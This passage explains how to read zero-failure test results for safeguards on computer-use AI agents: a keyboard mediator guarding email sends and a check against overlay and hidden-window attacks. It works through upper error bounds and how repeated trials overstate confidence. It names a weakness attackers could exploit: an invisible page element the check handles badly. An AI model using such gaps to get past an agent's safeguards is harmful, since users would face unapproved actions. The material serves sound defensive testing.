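| 30 | 9.5% |
| 45 | 6.4% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

How much a test without misses shows depends on how many chances it gave for the error in question. The 200 actions in the invented example included only five sends, so a result with no misses would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 45.1%. A test therefore has to include far more consequential keys than ordinary work does. Even 299 trials without a miss are compatible with a rate of almost 1%. At that rate, an agent that tries to send 20 emails a day would send an unapproved one about every five days.

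Only 36 of the email plan's 540 trials combine Ctrl+Enter with a dialog that opens between the check and delivery. If the mediator handled all 36 correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for that case would still be 8.0%, and that figure doesn't account for all 36 trials using the same page.

Xu's check stopped all 180 visible attacks and raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. If the trials are treated as independent, the upper bounds are 1.7% for missed attacks and 9.5% for false alarms. At a 9.5% false alarm rate, a user could face 19 false alarms in 200 actions.

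But the 180 trials covered only 12 combinations, each repeated 15 times. Nine paired three tasks with three styles of overlay (135 trials), and the other three were tasks with a hidden window (45 trials). If every repeat of a combination had to give the same result, the evidence would amount to 12 trials and the bound would be 22.1%. The real figure lies between that and the bound for 180 independent trials, depending on how much the repeats varied. The 45 hidden-window trials are especially alike, because all three tasks used the same checkout page and button, and only the message in the attacker's window changed. On their own, they would give a bound of 6.4% if counted as 45 independent trials, or 63.2% if counted as three.

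The developer of a keyboard mediator will learn more from 300 varied trials than from 20 situations repeated 15 times each. Even varied trials won't put an upper bound on an attacker's success rate, because an attacker can look for the one case that the mediator handles badly and use it every time. For Xu's check, that case would be an invisible page element.
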